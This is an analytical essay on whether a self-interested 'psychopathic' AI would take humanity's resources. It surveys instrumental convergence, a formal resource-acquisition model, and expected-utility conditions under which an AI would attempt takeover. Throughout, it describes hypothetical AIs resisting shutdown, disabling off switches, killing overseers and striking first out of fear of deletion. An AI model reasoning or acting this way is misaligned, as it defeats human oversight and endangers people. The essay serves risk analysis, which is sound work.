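# Would a psychopathic AI destroy humanity over resources? The argument and its critics

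## What is a psychopathic AI, and what does the argument say?

A psychopathic AI is a hypothetical artificial agent that pursues its own interests, is good at working out how to achieve them, and gives no weight to anyone else's. The term is not a medical diagnosis. According to the argument, such an agent would want the land, energy, computing power and money that people now use. If it were strong enough, it would take them, and humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future.

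Arguments of this kind go back to the late 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed that capable AI systems would tend to seek power and resources whatever task their designers had given them. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a split among a small group of pessimists who expect human extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and sceptics who doubt that the risk deserves even that much attention. The version discussed here adds that the AI is psychopathic, a term that has to be broken down into specific traits before anyone can say what such an AI would do.

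### The figure

The character of the psychopathic AI comes largely from the press. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) cites headlines such as the one in her title and a 2018 story that introduced "Norman" as the world's first psychopath AI. She thinks they combine two old fears, the heartless psychopath and the evil machine, into one archetype that is emotionless, amoral, entirely self-interested and therefore extremely dangerous. She then identifies two properties that AI agents and psychopaths really share.

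One psychopathic trait is a lack of moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, which lead people to take others' welfare into account when they act. Nerantzi distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which involves sharing the feeling. On the evidence she cites, people with psychopathic traits have reduced affective empathy but intact cognitive empathy, which is why psychopaths can manipulate people so well. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot can infer that a customer is angry and answer soothingly, but it cannot share the anger.

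The other shared property is instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends. Nerantzi has in mind the standard textbook design, an agent that chooses the action with the best expected outcome for its goal. If told to win at chess, such an agent might blackmail its opponent. She compares both the AI and the psychopath to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and perfectly selfish agent of neoclassical economics.

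Nerantzi lists large differences between AI agents and psychopaths. AI agents are not human, and there is not enough evidence to call them conscious or sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain). A psychopath could in principle feel guilt but does not, whereas a machine without sentience cannot feel it at all. AI agents also lack self-governance, since they select actions towards goals that someone else has set and cannot choose or reassess those goals. This last difference weakens the comparison. Nerantzi calls both parties "rational calculators of their own interest", but the chess machine blackmails to win, and it is hard to see how winning serves any interest of its own. Her analysis supports the view that an AI agent can be amoral and good at finding ways to reach its goals, but it gives little reason to think the agent is selfish.

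*Against Coercion* (2026) also uses the idea of a psychopathic AI, in a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might take the digital equivalent by deleting its own moral sense to become more efficient. This example has the same gap, because the pill would remove concern for others but the self-interest would have to come from something else.

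### The clinical concept and its limits

Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. A trained rater uses an interview and institutional records to score each of 20 items zero, one or two, for a total of up to 40. The customary threshold for psychopathy is 30. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 1% of the general population and 15 to 25% of prisoners meet it. The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers personality: superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, shallow feeling, and a lack of remorse and empathy. Factor 2 covers an unstable and antisocial way of life.

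Several Factor 2 items would make an AI less dangerous. They include impulsivity, irresponsibility, proneness to boredom, poor behavioural controls and a lack of realistic long-term plans. A machine with these traits would abandon its schemes halfway or give itself away while people could still stop it. Other items, such as juvenile delinquency and many short marriages, do not apply to machines.

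The argument therefore uses the "subclinical" or "successful" psychopath, who in Nerantzi's description scores high on Factor 1 and only mildly high on Factor 2, plans strategically and often does well in a white-collar career. There is a little evidence for this profile. Rodriguez and colleagues tested 811 imprisoned men and found that higher Factor 1 scores were linked to better verbal fluency, better verbal inhibition and a better grasp of proverbs, while antisocial traits were linked to worse inhibition. The effects were small, with the statistical models explaining between 1 and 7% of the variation in test scores. Neither group of traits was reliably linked to performance on a spatial planning puzzle. These data do not show the cold master planner of fiction, though a sample of prisoners may miss the successful cases.

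Researchers dispute whether people diagnosed with psychopathy lack empathy. The psychologist Ava Green, in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, reports a review of 66 studies, covering 5,711 people, in which 89% of the tests did not show less empathy in people with psychopathic traits. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, likewise found no association between psychopathy scores and performance on emotional tasks, although only eight studies met their criteria. Green adds that the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, does not list psychopathy as a formal diagnosis. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, goes further and wants courts to stop using the label.

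Other results point the opposite way. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy and found that psychopathy had the strongest negative link with affective empathy. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others on a questionnaire. Green suspects that the tests are too narrow, because a person may have ordinary empathy in the laboratory but switch it off when it gets in the way.

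The argument about AI does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it stipulates what its agent is like rather than inferring it from patients. In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Cooperman (2026) infers from Larsen's position that if there are no psychopaths, then the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care. That description fits the stipulated agent rather well. But stipulating the agent also means that clinical findings, such as how often psychopaths turn violent or keep their bargains, provide almost no evidence about what an AI would do.

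### Four traits in one

An agent can be selfish, uncaring, scornful or competitive without having the other three traits. The popular picture of a psychopathic AI combines all four.

Self-regard means giving final weight to one's own continuation or welfare. Nearly every human being has it, and most care about other people as well. Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. A machine that wanted nothing except to prove theorems would be indifferent to people and would have no self-regard either, since it would accept its own destruction if more theorems came of it. (Malice is something else again. A malicious agent counts human suffering as a gain, while an indifferent one gets nothing out of harm as such.)

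Contempt means seeing humans as inferiors, but it doesn't determine how an AI would treat them. People see dogs as inferior and still take care of them. Rivalry means seeing humans as competitors, and it depends on circumstances at least as much as on character. Two firms that bid for the same plot of land are rivals even if neither scorns the other, and the rivalry ends if a second plot comes up for sale. Contempt can even make rivalry less likely, because an AI that thought humans were feeble enough might not see them as competitors.

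The definition of a psychopathic AI includes only self-regard and indifference. An argument that also relies on contempt or rivalry needs separate reasons for attributing them to the AI.

### The premises

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to something else. For a psychopathic AI, its own continuation or welfare is a final goal, and power stations are an instrumental one. Harming humans need not be either kind of goal. The argument has five premises.

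- SELF-REGARD: the AI values only its own interests.
- APPETITE: more resources always serve those interests.
- RIVALRY: humans hold what it wants, or could block it from getting it.
- SUPERIORITY: it can take these things at an acceptable cost.
- NO BETTER OPTION: taking them serves it better than trading, bargaining or going elsewhere.

The conclusion is that the AI takes what it wants, and that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future (disempowerment).

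SELF-REGARD combines two of the traits above, because the word "only" brings in indifference. The RIVALRY premise is about the world rather than the AI's attitude, since humans may stand in the AI's way whether or not it thinks of them as competitors. APPETITE is stronger than the claim it comes from. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that most goals require resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. "Most" and "usually" allow for an agent with satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources would satisfy almost completely.

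The step to extinction depends heavily on the "always" in APPETITE. An AI that stopped after taking a tenth of the world's energy would leave humanity poorer but alive. Disempowerment requires less, because the AI only has to make sure people can never interfere with it, and it could do that while leaving them enough to live on.

SUPERIORITY and NO BETTER OPTION are easy to run together. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the key factor in whether an AI attacks is how much it expects from cooperation compared with conflict. In symbols, let *p* be the probability that an attempt to take everything succeeds, *G* the net gain if it does, *L* the loss if it fails, and *D* the value of the best peaceful alternative. Taking is the better choice only if

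*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *D*.

SUPERIORITY is the claim that *p* is high and that the losses from the attempt are tolerable. NO BETTER OPTION is the claim that the whole inequality holds. When *p* is well below one, the AI is less likely to win and also has less motive to try, which is Shulman's point about systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. When *p* equals one, the inequality becomes *G* > *D*, so even an AI certain to win would still have to prefer the spoils to the deal.

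Bales and colleagues organise the standard academic version of the argument around four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. The first three correspond roughly to APPETITE, SUPERIORITY and RIVALRY. The fourth has no counterpart here because the argument about a psychopathic AI assumes that one exists. Their four questions do not include SELF-REGARD or treat the comparison with peaceful alternatives as a separate step. Bales and colleagues also advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to show that a conclusion is plausible, not to prove it.

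### "Existential" and "default"

Writers on AI often call the outcome in the conclusion an existential risk, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers only extinction, from a broad sense, which also includes permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias. It attributes the broad sense to the philosopher Toby Ord, but adopts the narrow one because most of the public discussion is about extinction. The broad sense suits the present argument better because it includes a future in which humanity survives under a machine's permanent control.

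A default outcome is what would happen unless someone took specific measures to prevent it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. This claim leaves open how likely that outcome is, because people may take those measures. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses “by default” more strictly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), to mean without techniques that nobody has yet invented, so in his view the methods already in use would not prevent the outcome.

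The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), objected to an early version of the argument by Yudkowsky, which rested partly on the premise that AI is not "automatically nice". Caplan called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He asked for the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible. His objection is fair against any argument that relies on indifference alone. Most of people's encounters with agents who wish them neither well nor ill end peacefully, so the other premises have to show why an indifferent AI would be dangerous.

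### Indifference, malice and selfishness

Leading writers on AI risk usually start from an AI that is indifferent to humans, and seldom from one that is malicious or selfish. *But why would the AI kill us?* starts from Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" and adds that you are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. His argument doesn't require the AI to care about itself.

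Byrnes comes closest to describing a psychopathic AI. He expects a superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever this is selfishly beneficial, with callous indifference to who lives or dies. He exempts today's language models, which in his view get their abilities mostly by imitating people. But the mechanism he describes is the single-minded pursuit of an objective, and his example involves little selfishness. A system starts from the innocuous idea that it is good for a person to be happy, turns this into maximising the probability that the person is happy, and arrives at drugging them by force.

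## Why would such an AI want what humans use?

The usual answer is that an AI would want resources whatever its goal, because almost any goal takes matter and energy to achieve. People hold some of both and might also get in the way. If this reasoning is sound, it supports the APPETITE and RIVALRY premises. It began as an informal argument in 2007, and a small mathematical model of it followed in 2016.

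### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He explained the steps in a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Such a system gains from improving its own software, because each improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. It also gains from having consistent preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to act like the rational agents of economics, who choose the action with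 the highest expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

A rational agent will therefore usually protect its goal from alteration, because if the goal changed, it would stop working towards the present one. It will also protect itself and try to acquire what Omohundro considers the four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work).

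Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, and if the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting what others have, and nothing in the robot's goal counts against the last four.

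In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, while very smart people kept arguing against it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which contains positions and moves but no power cables. More computing power would therefore never lead the program to act on the wider world, according to the paper. This is true of ordinary chess programs, however strong, so Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that represent the world outside the game, including their own hardware, and can act on it. The psychopathic AI is defined as such a system.

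The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also limit the argument. Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, but he added that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. He wanted similar institutions for machines, along with cooperative goals. A drive in his sense is thus a reason that other reasons can outweigh, including some from outside the agent.

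### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The values Bostrom proposes are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, without any drive to do so, because not filing would interfere with much else that they want.

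Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This objection is weaker against a psychopathic AI, which would have only self-interested reasons not to take something useful.

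Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, such as faster computation, backup copies or defences, and that such projects could easily use up more than one planet. People accumulate wealth far beyond their needs partly for status, but he thought it unwarranted to suppose that a superintelligence with no social life would be content with enough hardware to run its mind.

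Bostrom thought that even a modest goal might have no natural stopping point. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check its count, since each check would make it slightly more certain. His example assumes that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent. He also noted that agents with weak technology, or with competitors of similar power, might not find expansion worthwhile.

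Humans enter the argument in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." These are separate reasons for harming people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates the first with an AI that does not dislike humans but finds that wiping them out is the most efficient way to prevent their opposition, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. But humans threaten an AI most while they can still switch it off, which is also when an attack on them is most likely to fail. As the AI grows stronger, humans become less of a threat, but they are still physical resources.

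### A universe made of regions

Bostrom and Omohundro made the argument in prose. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of the part about resources to answer critics who thought that an AI with no interest in humans would ignore them.

Their universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its present state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. It divides the pool among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool.

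The agent cares about the final state of the universe, and its utility is a sum over regions:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent picks whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. Let *h* be the region where humans live. The agent is indifferent to *h* if *U*ₕ has the same value whatever state *h* is in. An indifferent agent acts in *h* only to get resources for use elsewhere.

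A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may need some resources, but at every step returns at least what the agent put in, and at some step yields something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Taken literally, their definition is stricter than the example, because it requires each step to return what went in. A war of conquest with heavy early losses would not count as a cheap lunch, even if it eventually gained many times what was lost.

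Theorem 2 is the main result. Let *u* be the best outcome the agent can achieve outside *h* without any resources from *h*. Suppose that *h* contains a cheap lunch that uses only resources the rest of the agent's plan leaves free, and that the resources gained would make possible a plan elsewhere worth more than *u*. Then, if the agent is indifferent to *h*, every optimal plan takes resources from *h*. This is because a plan that takes nothing from *h* can score at most *u* elsewhere, and the state of *h* doesn't affect the total, so the plan that uses the gained resources scores higher.

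Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about *h* a little. Let Δ*u*ₕ be the difference in utility, to the agent, between the best and worst states that *h* could be in. If the plan that draws on *h* achieves more than *u* + Δ*u*ₕ elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes resources from *h*, because the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the agent could lose in *h*.

Both theorems are weaker than they may sound. They establish only that the agent takes something from *h*, so a plan that took one barrel of oil would satisfy them. They also apply to one given goal at a time and do not measure how many goals meet their conditions. Later work, such as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), addresses that question by drawing an agent's goals at random. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who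 already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They use an example to show an agent that strips a region almost bare.

### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Each region has a weight, and each 1 at the end adds its region's weight to the agent's utility.

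Suppose a universe has only two regions. The human region *h* holds two unburned bits, both 1. The other region, *g*, holds two 0s and has a weight of one. The agent starts without energy. If it leaves *h* alone, its best option is to burn one bit in *g* and use the energy to flip the other. The table gives the total utility of the three plans worth considering, for three weights on *h*.

| Plan | Weight of *h* = 0 | Weight of *h* = 0.1 | Weight of *h* = 0.6 |
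|---|---|---|---|
| Leave *h* alone; burn one bit in *g* to flip the other | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Burn one bit in *h* to flip one bit in *g* | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Burn both bits in *h* to flip both bits in *g* | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a weight of zero, the agent burns both bits in *h*. Burning a bit needs no energy, so it is a free lunch. Without *h*, the agent can reach at most *u* = 1. The energy from *h* raises this maximum to 2, and Theorem 2 applies.

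With a weight of 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 by burning *h* but gains 1 in *g*, so it burns both bits. The plans break even at a weight of 0.5, and at 0.6 the agent leaves *h* untouched. This agrees with Theorem 3, since Δ*u*ₕ is twice the weight and the condition 2 > 1 + Δ*u*ₕ holds only when the weight is below 0.5.

It does so only because the bits in *h* were already 1s. Suppose instead that they are 0s, that the people who live there like them that way, and that the agent gives *h* a weight of two. The agent now burns both bits in *g* and flips both bits in *h*, for a total of 4. It overwrites everything in the human region even though it cares about that region more than any other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore think that human preferences would probably fare badly even under an agent that cared about the state of the human region. This argument does not cover an agent that valued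 the people themselves and what they wanted.

The example also shows that an indifferent agent's treatment of *h* depends on whether it still has uses for energy after it has exhausted the other sources. The APPETITE premise is that it always does. With a third region that has a weight of zero and two unburned bits, the agent can flip both bits in *g* without touching *h*, and the energy from *h* would add nothing. Theorem 2 then no longer applies, and a weight of 0.1 on *h* is enough to protect it. If there are also two more 0s worth flipping, with a weight of one each, the agent burns *h* again, because it gets 4 by doing so and 3.2 by sparing it.

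Some goals reach a point where more energy no longer helps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. People proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, using far less than a planet's resources. More computers would add nothing to the finished proof except, on Bostrom's reasoning about the paperclips, a little more certainty that it is correct.

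### How much energy is there to take?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that the part of the real universe humans occupy is well worth stripping for resources. An average square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day and holds on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things and their remains, about ten times as much. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the same ratio, quoted from memory.

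On these figures, burning all the biomass on a square metre would yield as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the AI could do it only once. A year of sunlight would supply about 36 times as much. An AI that planned more than a few weeks ahead would therefore value the ground and the light much more than the organisms. People would still be at risk, because they need the same ground and light to grow food.

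These figures are gross, and the AI's decision depends on what remains after costs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects the AI to leave humans alone must show that stripping the biosphere would cost more than it yields. They find that hard to believe, given how readily humans have profited from the biosphere. Pointing to more energy elsewhere, such as in space, would not be enough, because the agent could take both. That point is sound, but humans profit from a biosphere that does not organise against them, and an AI that tried to take the land would have to count people's response among its costs.

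### What the model leaves out

People in the model cannot do much in response. They could make their own region harder to exploit, since how much an action yields can depend on the region's state. But regions affect each other only through the agent's own resources, so nobody in *h* can reach *g* and turn the agent off. The theorems therefore don't cover Bostrom's point that humans are potential threats. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can represent the agent's "death" only crudely, and that it handles other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict how its actions will turn out in regions that contain them. In the model, trade is another way to extract resources, and the agent uses it when nothing else yields more.

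In the Bit Universe, allowing for the possibility that an attack fails can change what the agent does. Suppose that, in the two-region version with a weight of zero on *h*, the attempt to burn *h* succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, people destroy the agent before it has flipped anything. The attempt is now worth 2*p* on average, while leaving *h* alone is worth 1 for certain, so the agent attacks only if *p* is above one half. The original model in effect sets *p* to one.

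The claim that resources are never detrimental also depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, provided that its existing options stay available, keep their value and require no more resources than before. This version is strictly true, but acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke reactions that make the resources worth less. For example, a country that seizes a neighbour's oilfield may lose all the buyers for its oil.

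The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser, which compares every feasible plan and picks the best. No real system could do this, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that such an agent would have to be more or less omniscient. They are still confident that a powerful system that only approximated it would very likely strip the same regions if it could figure out how. This judgement about real systems is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. It also assumes that the system is trying to maximise something about the state of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that training a system with rewards does not show that it explicitly maximises those rewards when people use it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would accept this limitation, since one of their two suggestions for avoiding the danger is not to build maximisers at all.

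The assumption that utility adds up across regions is stronger than the proof of Theorem 2 needs. The proof would also work for an agent that wanted a thousand paperclips in total, wherever they were, although a sum over regions cannot express that goal. But the proof does require that nothing the agent values elsewhere depends on the state of *h*. An agent that wanted living mathematicians to read its theorems, or wanted people to admire it, would break this condition. It would have a reason to keep some humans alive, though not necessarily many, and they might not be free. A self-regarding AI could well want admiration, so the psychopathic AI may not meet the condition.

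The model does not assume that the AI is selfish. The agent is outside the universe it acts on and has no body in any region, and its utility function contains no term for its own survival or welfare. One could represent a psychopathic AI by letting *g* be its own data centre and the 1s in *g* its own welfare. The theorems would hold for that AI, but they would hold equally well if the 1s were paperclips or proofs. Scientific American makes a similar point about a robot whose sole task is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, but only because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked on the model, also does not mention selfishness in the key points of *The Problem* (2024), its explanation of why it expects superintelligence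 built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

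## Does selfishness lead to conflict, and does the argument need it?

Selfishness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the conflict the argument predicts. Even an AI with no concern for itself can have strong reasons to take resources that humans use, while a selfish AI can be content with a small share. Whether a selfish AI attacks depends on how much it wants, how it views risk and what threatens it. It also depends on what the AI counts as itself, which is much less obvious for software than for people.

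### Conflict without selfishness

Suppose all the resources within an AI's reach add up to 1. If the AI lives in peace with humans, it gets 0.1. If it tries to take over, it gets everything with probability 0.95, and otherwise people destroy it and it gets nothing. If the AI's utility equals its resources, attacking has an expected utility of 0.95 and peace has 0.1, so it attacks.

As in the model of regions, it makes no difference whether the AI spends the resources on its own pleasure or on paperclips. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

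A paperclip maximiser may be even more dangerous than a selfish AI, because it does not mind dying. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of winning everything, while peace would leave the AI half. Suppose also that half of all successful takeovers would wreck the AI's own hardware but leave its automated factories running. The selfish AI expects only 0.475 from attacking, so it prefers peace, which gives it 0.5. The paperclip maximiser still expects 0.95 from attacking, because the factories would keep making paperclips without it, so it prefers to attack.

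Even an AI that cared about people might turn on them. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that values only human welfare but is so averse to risk that it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) worries that perfectly impartial agents might want to replace humanity with digital minds that take fewer resources to run and are easier to keep happy.

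Selfishness does add one source of conflict. A selfish AI has its own survival as a final goal, so it would resist being replaced even by a system that did exactly the same work. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would let people switch it off if its replacement made more paperclips. Bostrom noted that software agents can easily change bodies or duplicate themselves, so preserving a particular copy may matter little for achieving their goals.

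The argument can therefore do without the self-interest in the SELF-REGARD premise.

### An AI that wants little

A selfish AI might want only a secure data centre and a steady supply of electricity. To represent satiable preferences of this sort, let the utility of a share *r* of all resources be

*u*(*r*) = *r* / (*r* + 0.001).

This AI is 50% satisfied with a thousandth of all resources and 99% satisfied with a tenth. A successful takeover would raise that to 99.9%, but the AI would have to risk everything it has to gain the extra 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

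| The AI's preferences and situation | Peace | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equal to resources | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| Satiable utility | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| Satiable utility, with a 10% chance that humans shut the AI down in peacetime | 0.891 | 0.949 |

The AI in the second row is selfish, indifferent to people and has a 95% chance of winning, but it still keeps the peace. A peaceful share of about 1.9% of all resources would be enough to keep it from attacking. The share it needs depends heavily on its chance of winning, rising from about 0.1% at even odds to 9% at a 99% chance. In those two cases, an AI whose utility equalled its resources would want more than 50% and more than 99%.

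In 2010, Shulman concluded from this kind of reasoning that if people could not make AIs reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands for resources were easy to meet. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it gains by successful aggression.

Diminishing returns alone are not enough to deter takeover. If the AI's utility were the square root of its resources, each addition would be worth less than the last, but takeover would still have the higher expected utility, 0.95 compared with 0.32. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function with an upper limit, because without one some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile, however poor the odds.

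Thornley and MacAskill propose the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly it loses interest in more. Suppose *α* is 0.01, and the AI sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe and only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It would then cooperate for about $394, or roughly ten cents a day when spread over time. If *α* is 10,000 times smaller, the price is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which they think a superintelligent worker would easily earn. They argue that a clever AI would have no obvious reason to abandon these preferences, because they are consistent, even though most people would think it foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

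Satiable preferences can make an AI less interested in conquest but also encourage smaller crimes. An AI with a much higher *α* would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Developers may have some influence over an AI's preferences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports a method that makes language models more risk-averse by training them on a written description of the desired character. However, Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. Developers would have to hope that caution learned from small gambles carried over to decisions about attempting a takeover.

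A more serious difficulty is that an AI may want many things. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes a hypothetical superintelligence with perhaps millions of strange preferences. If some of them are open-ended, the AI would rather not share the universe with anyone. The worked example supports this worry if 5% of the weight in the AI's utility goes to something that grows in proportion to its resources and the other 95% remains satiable. Peace is then worth 0.946 and takeover 0.949, so this small open-ended want is enough to make the AI choose war. At even odds of winning, though, the same AI would strongly prefer peace.

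Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) discusses a similar mixture, an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones might determine what the AI does next, which could include rebelling. But the AI would also have more to lose if its developers caught it.

### A contented AI may still be afraid

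In the third row of the table, the AI has as much as before, but people might shut it down. A 10% chance of this lowers the value of peace to 0.891, which makes takeover the better option again. Takeover is better whenever the risk of shutdown is above about 4.1%. An AI that wanted to be running in the distant future would have to add up the risk over the years, and at 1% a year the total would pass 4.1% in the fifth year.

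If attacking and not attacking would each give the AI nearly everything it wants, its choice depends on which gives it the better chance of survival. Let *p* be the probability that a takeover succeeds and *q* the probability that humans shut the AI down in peacetime. The satiable AI attacks, approximately, when *p* > 1 − *q*, which is the same as *p* + *q* > 1. The Redwood Research essay gives a similar rule, that a satiated AI has no reason to take over unless it is more confident that it would win than that its developers will keep satisfying it.

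A weak AI with *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.3 is well below the threshold. The danger is greatest when the AI is strong enough to win and people are still strong enough to destroy it, because both facts give it a reason to strike first. Offering it more resources would not help. In the third row, even a peace that gave the AI everything would be worth only 0.899 to it, against 0.949 for takeover. Reducing the AI's risk of being destroyed would help, since any risk below 4.1% restores the peace.

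The third row also assumes that an AI faces no further danger once it has taken over. This might be false if it needed people to repair its power stations, or if other AIs were waiting to attack it. An AI that fears shutdown therefore has to compare the dangers of a world with humans to those of a world without them. With a 10% chance of destruction after victory, the value of takeover drops to 0.854, and peace is again the better choice despite the threat of shutdown.

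Thornley and MacAskill consider a subtler kind of fear. An AI that disliked uncertainty might want control because human behaviour makes the future hard to predict. In a version of their paperclip example, they find that this motive raises the payment needed for cooperation only from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18, however unpredictable people are. But their result assumes that the AI is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. The AI in the third row has a 90% chance of a peaceful life and a 95% chance of victory, so it does not meet this condition.

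Desperation can have an even stronger effect than fear. An AI that was sure people were about to delete it would lose nothing by trying a takeover with a 1% chance of success. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) models agents that must survive to keep acting, and identifies when this pressure makes them seek or avoid risks. Such an agent can be at odds with the people it works for, because they do not face the same threat.

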